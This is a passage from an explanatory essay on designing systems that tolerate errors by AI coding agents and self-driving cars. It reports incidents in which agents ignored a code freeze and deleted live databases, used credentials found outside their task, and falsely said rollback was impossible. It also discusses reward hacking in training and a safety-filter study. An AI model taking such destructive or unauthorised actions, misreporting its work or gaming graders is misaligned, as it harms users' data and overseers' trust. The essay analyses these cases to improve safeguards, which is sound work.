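
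The "hot mess" result from Hägele and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the pessimistic view. They found that models' failures became less consistent as tasks grew longer, and an agent that behaves erratically is bad at searching for gaps. If that pattern holds, barriers designed to catch blunders are the right ones to build. But on the coding tasks, they measured error by which tests an agent's code failed, so an agent that successfully gamed the tests would have counted as making no error.

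Long tasks can also produce consistent failures. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its target in four separate runs. In Vaid's experiments, a single visible example raised cheating from a minority of agents to nearly all of them. Hägele and colleagues themselves conclude that their finding makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. They think a capable model is less likely to consistently pursue a goal of its own, so goals that developers mistakenly train into it make up a larger share of the problem.

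### A bad score as a latent condition

The opposing view is that a badly specified goal is a latent condition, so the system approach applies to training as much as to a hospital ward or a cockpit. On this view, the people who design the training score have a role like that of the managers in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude Mythos 5 contains a clear example. The company trained one version on tasks with a genuine blocker, where only stopping earned a reward, and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but within normal variation, and staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour. In a later experiment, a branch of the same training run with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point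 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

In a few of Mythos 5's simulated computer tasks in training, a fault made the intended solution unavailable, and the model sometimes tried guessing passwords or inventing data instead. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it reasoned that such acts were acceptable because the setting was simulated. The training setting was simulated, so the habit did no harm there.

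Training that encourages cheating can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking, attacked in 38% of runs. Repairing a faulty grader may therefore prevent harm well beyond the task it scores.

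The case for treating training in this way has gaps, however. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the milder forms it saw in training did not become more common as training went on. Fixing every known flaw might also leave the underlying tendency in place. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates a good grader earns the same score as a faithful one, so training cannot penalise it.

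A flaw in training also differs from Reason's latent conditions because its effects stay with the operator. A nurse who leaves an understaffed ward is no longer affected by the understaffing, but an agent trained with a faulty grader carries the effects into every later task, as does every copy of it. Safety staff who inspect only the workplace will miss this kind of flaw.

Checking the test environment would still have been enough to prevent these four incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Like keeping only £5,000 in the account, cutting the connection limits the damage whether the agent is careless, misinformed or trying to escape.

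## Which safeguards against slips also work for AI agents?

Most safeguards against human slips have a direct equivalent for AI agents. Agents are easier to protect than people in one respect, because they can act only through software, and whoever writes that software decides which actions are possible. A cockpit designer, by contrast, can make two levers feel different but can't stop a pilot from reaching for the wrong one.

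| Safeguard | For a person | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing malformed actions | A web form rejects 31 February as a date. | An editing tool rejects code with a missing bracket. |
| Narrow permissions | A shop assistant's key opens the till but not the safe. | The agent's password lets it read customer records but not delete them. |
| Separate test and live systems | A trainee pilot practises in a simulator. | The agent works on a copy of the database. |
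| Dry run | A forester marks the trees to fell before anyone starts cutting. | A command lists the files it would delete, and deletes nothing. |
| Confirmation | A bank phones a customer before sending a large transfer. | A person approves each deletion before it happens. |

Software can enforce narrow permissions or a separate test system regardless of what the agent does. Dry runs and confirmations help only if somebody reads them carefully, and people who supervise agents often don't.

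### A checker that refuses broken code

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that agents are a new kind of computer user and need software designed for them, just as human programmers benefit from editors with built-in help. They wrote a small set of simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The edit command checked code for errors without running it. If an edit would introduce a serious syntax error, such as a missing bracket, the command discarded the edit, showed the agent the error with the code before and after the change, and asked it to try again.

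The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real faults in open-source Python projects. A fault counted as fixed if the project's tests passed afterwards.

| What the agent worked with | Faults fixed, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary command line | 33 (11.0%) |
| New commands, but no edit command | 31 (10.3%) |
| New commands, with an edit command but no checker | 45 (15.0%) |
| New commands, with an edit command and the checker | 54 (18.0%) |

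The checker added nine fixes, a gain small enough that chance could explain part of it. Still, the checker plausibly helped, because without it an agent that left a stray bracket in a file often kept re-editing the same few lines. Even with the checker, just over half of the runs on a larger set of 2,294 faults included at least one rejected edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit.

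A syntax checker has no information about what the agent is trying to do, so it catches only errors of form and misses what Reason calls mistakes. In about half of the failed runs, the agent made mistakes of this kind, writing valid code that did the wrong thing or solved the problem too narrowly.

Some designs borrowed from human software made agents perform worse. Yang and colleagues tried a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many text editors do. Agents tended to step through every match until they had used up their budget, and they fixed 12.0% of the faults, compared with 15.7% when they had no search tool. A person would have skimmed the first few results and searched for something more specific.

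This result comes from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Current models probably make far fewer syntax errors, so the same checker would probably help them less. Tests on newer models have concentrated instead on checks that stop well-formed but dangerous commands.

### Tools that are hard to misuse

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises developers to "poka-yoke" their tools. The term comes from Japanese manufacturing and means making errors difficult or impossible. In its example, Anthropic's own coding agent sometimes edited the wrong file after moving to a different folder, because the tool accepted relative paths such as "reports/june.csv", which point to different files depending on the agent's current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which give a file's full location, and found that the model then used it "flawlessly".

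The fault is a mode error, like the aircraft crew's, and the repair is a forcing function, since the ambiguous instruction no longer works.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from September 2025, extends the advice. It suggests naming a field "user_id" instead of "user", which could mean a name, an email address or a number, and rejecting any input that isn't an ID. It also recommends error messages that explain how to correct the input. Claude retrieved information more accurately when tools identified things by meaningful names instead of long strings of random letters and digits. Too many tools, or tools with overlapping purposes, can confuse an agent about which to use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has about 20 tools and a high bar for adding another, according to the company's *Seeing like an agent*.

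Most of this advice would be familiar to any designer of control panels. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the syntax checker, because it is mainly a company's account of what worked on its own products. Anthropic says precise changes to tool descriptions helped Claude Sonnet 3.5 reach a record score on a software-repair test, but gives no figure for how much they contributed.

### Eleven warnings and one database

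The Replit agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 had been told not to make changes, but no barrier prevented it from doing so. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

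The missing safeguard was the separation of test and live systems. Replit gave each app a single database for both experiments and real customers, and the agent could change it. SaaStr wondered whether it was partly at fault for never imagining that the test and live databases were the same. Lemkin also could not enforce the freeze, because Replit had no mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without being able to act on it.

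Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, blamed the setup, saying the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days, Replit was testing separate development and live databases with users, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company also announced a planning-only mode, easier rollback, and agent access to Replit's documentation. The agent's earlier lack of access may explain the false claim about recovery.

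According to Replit, its agent can now read a copy of the live database but cannot change the original. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the test database to the live one. If the agent had removed a column of phone numbers during testing, publishing would presumably remove the real phone numbers too. With the two databases separated, publishing is therefore the step that needs a careful check.

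### A nine-second deletion

PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 even though it already had separate test and live systems. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had given the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in the test system.

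1. The agent found that a login credential did not match.
2. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.
3. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single delete command.

Deleting the volume took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups, so PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the missing data, according to Tom's Hardware.

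Several safeguards were missing. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He says that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, the separation between test and live systems failed because one token gave access to both.

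Railway also protected people better than programs. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same instruction directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately and permanently, because it assumed that a program does what its author wants. Another customer had deleted a volume this way on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that the 48-hour window did not apply. The latent condition was therefore visible before the agent encountered it.

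Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and began delaying the deletion of backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the aim is to protect against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Abdelwahab blames both the agent, which treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else, and Railway's design. Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more.

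Crane also asked the agent why it had acted and published its "confession", which said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the agent made a mistake, not a slip. A token that cannot delete volumes is a safeguard against slips, but it would also have stopped this deletion, because the command fails whether the operator slipped, planned badly or ignored a rule.

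### Written rules, speed and tired approvers

Both agents were under written rules, which are weak constraints. Cursor's standing instructions prohibited its agent from running destructive "git" commands, which manage versions of code, unless the user asked. The agent instead deleted a storage volume, which the wording did not strictly cover. Clearer wording would help only up to a point, because Replit's agent ignored an unambiguous freeze. Warnings in capital letters do about the same job for an agent as safety posters do for factory workers. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement has to be built into the systems the agent acts on.

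Narrow permissions also have to cover access that nobody deliberately gave the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other tokens. A person who finds a colleague's key usually knows that it is not theirs to use. It is safer to assume that an agent might use any credential it can reach, and to keep powerful ones off the machine.

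An AI agent can do damage too quickly for anyone to step in. In September 2026 Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders, so emptying one can empty the other. At PocketOS the recovery interval was nine seconds, too short for even an alert supervisor, but Railway's delay extends it to two days.

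An alternative is to have a person approve each step before it happens. Anthropic has tested this in Claude Code, which used to ask permission before most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, but most were probably harmless, so that rate is weak evidence of how well approval catches dangerous steps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

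Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode uses a second AI model to check each risky action before it runs. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on.

| | Filter blocked it | Filter allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the filter alone. The people refused 5% of the commands that the filter missed, well below their overall refusal rate, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

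Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for making the filter the default. The testers were in a practice environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so a developer protecting a real company's data might check more carefully. But many real users have stopped checking, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the filter missed 17%. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

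That advice makes sense if the reviewer sees few requests and each one matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A dry run gives a reviewer something similar to read. Anthropic's incident log includes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent issued a command to delete the shared copies on a remote server that matched a pattern, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A dry run that listed each item to be deleted and its location would have made any misunderstanding easy to spot.

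Confirmations need redesigning too. Some websites make people type an item's name before deleting it, which interrupts absent-minded clicking. An agent can fill in the name as easily as any other field, so Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner's phone. Wang and colleagues found that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on its setup. They conclude that users need controls between approving every step and handing over the whole job.

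### Do agents get tired?

Aviation safety trainers use the "dirty dozen", twelve conditions that lead people into error, such as fatigue, distraction and pressure. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, look for an equivalent of each in AI agents. An agent is "fatigued" when a task requires more information than it can process at once, and it may then lose track of its safety instructions. It is "distracted" when something in its input draws its attention away from a policy. It is "complacent" when it relies on what it learned in training even though newer information is available.

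This leads them to argue for the system approach. Developers usually respond to a bad action by retraining the model, which treats the agent much as the person approach treats a careless worker. Bellay and colleagues want designers to also work on the connection between the agent and the system. Their proposals include tools that accept only a limited vocabulary, so that other software can check each request, and a step in which the agent works out the consequences of its plan before acting. They also warn about misleading tools, such as a command labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. Crane's token was a real case of this problem, since he had created it for web addresses but it could also delete a database.

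The paper reports no experiments, and some of its parallels between people and agents are strained. In its table, "lack of assertiveness" means that an agent's output is not relevant enough for whatever uses it next, but in the text it means that the agent loses track of its instructions. The parallels are most useful where they suggest a remedy, which is often different from the human one. A tired nurse needs sleep, whereas Bellay and colleagues suggest that an overloaded agent hand data-heavy parts of the job to other agents, which report back only what matters.

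Yang and colleagues had already tested a simple version of this idea. Their software kept the five most recent results of the agent's commands in full and cut each older one to a single line. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18.0% of the faults with this trimming and 15.0% with the full history, the same difference that the syntax checker made.

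## Can limiting where a self-driving car operates do the work of a forgiving road?

Narrow permissions keep an AI agent away from commands it might misuse. The operational design domain (ODD) of a self-driving car similarly limits it to the places and conditions that the company decides its software can handle. This limit can replace a forgiving road when the company can enforce it with a map or a timetable. It works much less well when the car itself has to recognise that it is somewhere it should not be.

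### Writing down the limits

SAE International defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is designed for. These can include geography, time of day, weather, and the presence of certain kinds of road or traffic. A car can still make errors within its ODD, and it may happen to drive well in fog outside its ODD.

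ISO 34503, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sorts operating conditions into three categories. Scenery covers the place itself, including road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels and temporary features such as roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users and the car's own speed.

Suppose a company runs robotaxis on the streets of one city. Part of its ODD might look like this.

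| Category | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped streets with limits up to 45 mph | Freeways, unpaved roads | The map |
| Scenery (temporary) | One lane closed for roadworks, with room to pass | A street closed from end to end | City notices, or the car's sensors |
| Environmental conditions | Day and night, light or moderate rain | Snow, thick fog, flooded streets | Weather forecasts, then the car's sensors |
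| Dynamic elements | Ordinary traffic, cyclists, pedestrians | A junction where police direct traffic by hand | The car's sensors |

The company also needs a default for conditions that nobody thought to list. Allowing them by default would put a street covered in firefighting foam inside the ODD, while forbidding them would make the cars keep stopping for unfamiliar but harmless conditions.

In California, the state has the final say over a company's ODD. A draft of the state's rules from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars companies from deploying driverless cars until the department approves their application. Waymo has widened its ODD in steps under this system. According to CBS News, it could once operate in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved a larger area in Northern California, shown on a map from the California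 Public Utilities Commission. In August 2026, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for an expanded ODD and a new vehicle.

### Two ways to reduce harm

The harm that a fleet does in any one setting is roughly

harm = miles driven there × errors per mile × harm per error

A forgiving road lowers the harm per error. An operating limit cuts the miles driven to zero in the settings it rules out.

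Suppose a fleet drives 1,000,000 miles a week on city streets and 200,000 on freeways, and makes one serious error every 100,000 miles on both. An error does one unit of harm on a street and five on a freeway, where speeds are higher. Streets and freeways then each account for 10 units of harm a week. Better barriers that halve the harm of a freeway error cut the total from 20 to 15. Taking the fleet off freeways cuts it to 10, or to 12 if those miles move to city streets.

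In this example the limit does better than the barrier, and it is also faster to change. A company can change a map in an afternoon, while rebuilding a freeway takes years. But a barrier protects against errors that nobody predicted, while a company can draw a useful limit only if it knows where its cars are likely to go wrong. The barrier also protects everyone who uses the road, whereas the limit affects only one company's cars.

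People also work under operating limits. Many places bar newly licensed teenagers from driving late at night, and pilots not qualified to fly by instruments must stay out of cloud. Aviation has a long record of such pilots flying on as visibility worsens, realising too late that they are in cloud, and losing control. The rule is clear, but the pilot has to apply it while misjudging the weather.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

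A self-driving car can fail in a similar way even when its sensors work. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it, according to TTNews. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains the company's account. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator, and a recall of this kind usually changes software or operating rules while the cars stay in service.)

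Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the incident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Neither measure requires a car to judge how deep the water is, which makes the restriction more reliable than the behaviour it replaced.

NHTSA did not treat the restriction as a final remedy; it recorded that Waymo had supplied none and told the company to file an amended report. The restriction was aimed at higher-speed roads, and Waymos still got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets in November.

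### Freeway work zones, April to November 2026

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger's post from that week, which said the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

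According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and at other times gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. With the second fault, a car might drive through a gap in the cones to keep clear of a truck. Better sensors would help only with the first fault.

On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 entries into work zones by then. In the original filing, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements without giving details. According to the amended version, Waymo had begun installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every affected car by 29 June. Waymo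 had restricted freeway driving within a day but took about four weeks to begin installing the fix. Bay Area freeways reopened later than others, around the end of July.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and to rank them above other hazards. It also made a car slow down whenever the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down works like a forgiving road, because it reduces the harm of an error the car may already have made. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistance staff do more for a car that had entered one.

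The entries resumed in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. The recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes a software update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three Waymos entered coned-off freeway lanes.

On 11 November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The department cited three Waymos that entered a work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, despite earlier restrictions and corrections, and one that tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways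 After A Series Of Incidents*, dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November. If those dates are right, the Burlingame entry was separate from the one on 9 November, which also involved three cars.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a second freeway recall, this time for its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, compares the interim remedy, which simply removes the cars' ability to use freeways, with the one for floods. Waymo was still developing a lasting remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

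Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and noted that they caused no injuries or collisions. The absence of injuries matters, but "isolated" is a poor description, because 15 of the 24 or more entries came on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. One would expect such clusters from copies of one program.

### Which limits hold

The three recalls suggest judging an operating limit by what enforces it. A map is enough to enforce "no freeways". "No flooded roads" is harder to enforce, though operators can use a weather forecast to keep cars off roads that might flood. "No closed lanes" usually depends on the car recognising a row of cones, which was one of the things Waymo's cars got wrong.

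Rough arithmetic shows why better recognition is slow to solve the problem. Suppose a fleet drives a million freeway miles a week, meets a closed lane every 10,000 miles, and recognises 99% of the closures. It enters one of the 100 closed lanes it meets each week. If an update raises recognition to 99.9%, the fleet still enters a closed lane about every ten weeks, and more often as it grows. Taking the fleet off the freeway stops these entries immediately. Waymo's software updates in June and November may well have reduced the rate of entries, but with a work crew in the lane, the DMV did not consider a lower rate enough.

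Other hazards can't be avoided by limiting where the car drives. Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo can't map in advance where police will direct traffic, so it had little to restrict short of closing the service. It changed the software instead, finishing the update on 6 November.

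A well-designed ODD therefore uses limits that can be enforced with a map, clock or forecast wherever possible, even if this excludes some places where the car would have been safe. For the remaining limits, the car needs a safe response when it is unsure whether it is still within them. The minimal risk condition is meant to provide this, but it is of little use if the car misreads the evidence that it has left its ODD.

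### Changing the road for machines

Road authorities can also make the limits easier for a machine to detect. This is a kind of forgiving road for software, although most of the changes are to data rather than the physical road.

Work-zone data feeds are the most obvious case. The US Department of Transportation has published a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, that road authorities can use to announce where and when lanes will close. A car that receives the announcement can avoid the closure without recognising any cones. The six entries in Phoenix are indirect evidence for such feeds, because crews had planned those closures in advance and an accurate notice should have been enough to route the cars elsewhere.

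The autumn entries are a reason for caution because they came after Waymo had changed its operations to identify planned closures. Those closures may have been missing from the company's information, or in a slightly different place from the one announced. The filings count the entries but not the closures that the cars avoided, so we can't tell from them how much the advance information helped. Crews also close lanes at short notice after a crash, and those closures don't appear in a feed until someone adds them.

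New regulations in California let local emergency officials send companies a temporary "do not enter" zone, Sierra Daily News reports. Driverless cars must stay out of the zone, and any already inside must leave. This could keep cars away from a fire or police operation even if they cannot recognise one, provided that officials issue the zone in time and the company promptly passes it to its cars. The rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

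Companies also choose mapped pick-up points so that a robotaxi stops at a quiet kerb rather than beside a busy junction. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody seems to have published crash rates with and without these points.

Dedicated lanes have the longest record, if the closed tracks of airport shuttles count. A closed track contains almost nothing to misread. It is both an operating limit and an altered environment, since it confines the shuttle and keeps everyone else out, but the shuttle can go only where somebody has built a track. A painted lane on an ordinary road offers much weaker protection, because human drivers can swerve into it and road crews can dig it up.

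Older methods can also still protect people in work zones. Traffic cones are light so that a driver who clips one is not hurt, which means they protect the crew only if drivers understand them. A concrete barrier, or a truck with a crash cushion parked behind the crew, stops a car whether a person or an AI is driving. Crews already use this equipment, though it is slow and expensive to set up for a short job. It would make a robotaxi's recognition errors much less dangerous to workers.

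### What the limit costs

Removing freeways from the ODD shrinks the service. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that after the pause the whole fleet went back to running mainly on local roads and minor state highways. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel to continue collecting the evidence the DMV requires before lifting the ban.

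The restriction can also reduce safety, depending on how passengers travel instead. The fleet in the earlier example did 20 units of harm a week, half of it on freeways. If its freeway passengers switch to human drivers who make serious errors twice as often, those 200,000 miles produce 20 units of harm instead of 10. The fleet's own harm falls to 10 units, but the city's total rises from 20 to 30.

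This argument would count strongly against the ban if Waymos were known to be much safer than human drivers on freeways, but the independent comparison by Teoh and colleagues left out freeways. The ban also protects road workers, who gain nothing from the ride and can't choose which cars pass them. Until a comparison of similar quality covers freeways, the DMV's demand for evidence before lifting the ban seems reasonable.

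A company that wants to widen its ODD has an incentive to present its existing safety record as evidence. Besides lacking freeway miles, that record has two problems. None of the freeway entries led to a collision, so a record based on crashes would not show them. Restricting operation can also improve the figures without improving the driving. When a robotaxi service shuts down for a flood, human drivers who crash that day still count towards the human rate. This effect is probably small in cities with mild weather, but it would be larger in a city with hard winters.

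### How far a safety record carries over

Insurers face this problem whenever a robotaxi company enters a new city, because they have to set a price before the cars have driven there. Jang's paper on insurance pricing starts from the usual solution, which is to combine the city's own record with the average for all the cities where the company operates. In a simplified version of Jang's model, the weight given to the city's own record is

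Z = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + 1)

where *n* is the number of crashes on record in that city and τ² measures how much crash rates differ between cities. (Strictly, it is the variance of the logarithm of the rates.) The weight runs from 0, where the estimate is just the average, to 1, where it is just the city's own record.

Suppose a company's cars average 5 crashes per million miles and τ² is 0.1, so a typical city's crash rate is within about a third of that average. The company enters a city where its cars turn out to crash 10 times per million miles.

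| Crashes on record in the new city | Weight on the city's own record | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the cars have not started | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 9.3 |

The estimate is at its worst when the company is asking for permission to start, and it takes dozens of crashes to correct.

Jang tested a fuller version on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The formula gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of the estimate for even the best-documented city came from the shared average. Sharing data between cities predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone, so a safety record does carry over in part between cities. The low weights can't show how large that part is, because the formula also gives a low weight when cities are alike.

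The standard method treats a mile in Phoenix and a mile in Miami as interchangeable, although the two cities differ in their junctions, pedestrians and weather. This is a problem when the ODD expands, because software trained mostly on Phoenix streets may do worse on San Francisco's denser grid. Jang proposes giving more weight to miles driven in places that resemble the new one. Because downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs, Jang's method compares small areas by features such as road layout, population density and past crashes among human drivers, rather than by distance.

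Four cities are too few to show whether this refinement helps. Jang calculates that its advantage would become detectable with about 12 cities. Waymo now carries passengers in 15 cities, but more than 90% of the miles in Jang's data came from three, and a city with few miles adds little to the test.

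## Can AI operators notice their mistakes and recover from them?

Operating limits and narrow permissions prevent some errors, but others still get through. The harm these cause depends on whether anyone notices them in time and can reverse them, the two conditions that Rasmussen linked to recovery in 1985. People notice their own slips so often that designers of error-tolerant systems assume they will. AI agents miss many of their errors and often fail to repair the ones they notice. They recover more often when an outside check reveals the error and other software restores an earlier state, but some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

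### Asking a model to check its own answer

The simplest way to get a model to catch its errors is to ask it to review its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that this did not improve models' reasoning unless they also received outside information. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), summarizing this research, notes that models sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one when they reconsider.

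Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. On review, it fixes 15% of its wrong answers (3 of 20) and spoils only 5% of its right ones (4 of 80), yet its score falls from 80 to 79. A more accurate model has more right answers that it could spoil.

Outside feedback helped models correct their mistakes. They wrote better code when they could see the results of running it, and they corrected answers more reliably with a search engine or a calculator. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024) surveyed the field and found that self-correction worked where reliable outside feedback was available, or after developers had trained the model further on a large number of examples. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) suggests that the bottleneck was finding the error.

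A more accurate model does not always correct a larger share of its own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a 2025 comparison of three models. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its own errors. The strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7%, probably because its few errors were harder to spot. If neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones, the strongest would still end up with about 5 wrong answers in 100, compared with 25 for GPT-3.5.

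### The same error in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the model continued an answer of its own that already stated that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user's message contained the claim. The models often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own answer.

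Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's text) / (accuracy when it is in the user's text)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error but only 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger of two commercial models in the test, it was 41.4%.

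Most of this gap came from how developers had trained the models. Words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", hardly appear in the example conversations used to train ordinary chat models, but they are common in examples written by reasoning models. When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Training one of the models on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections shrank it by 76.0%.

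These remedies work on planted errors that the model can recognise, but real errors are harder to catch. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known the right answers to the ones they missed, in which case a fresh look by the same model would not help much. That is consistent with Song's result that Claude, reviewing its own work in fresh sessions, found 43% of the errors planted in it.

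A model that reliably agrees with itself is not necessarily safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write something with a required property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether it had that property. Models whose judgements matched their writing more often were also more likely to repeat clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. Ten models are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern fits Kim and colleagues' finding that reviewing models approve errors they would have made themselves.

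### A hundred steps

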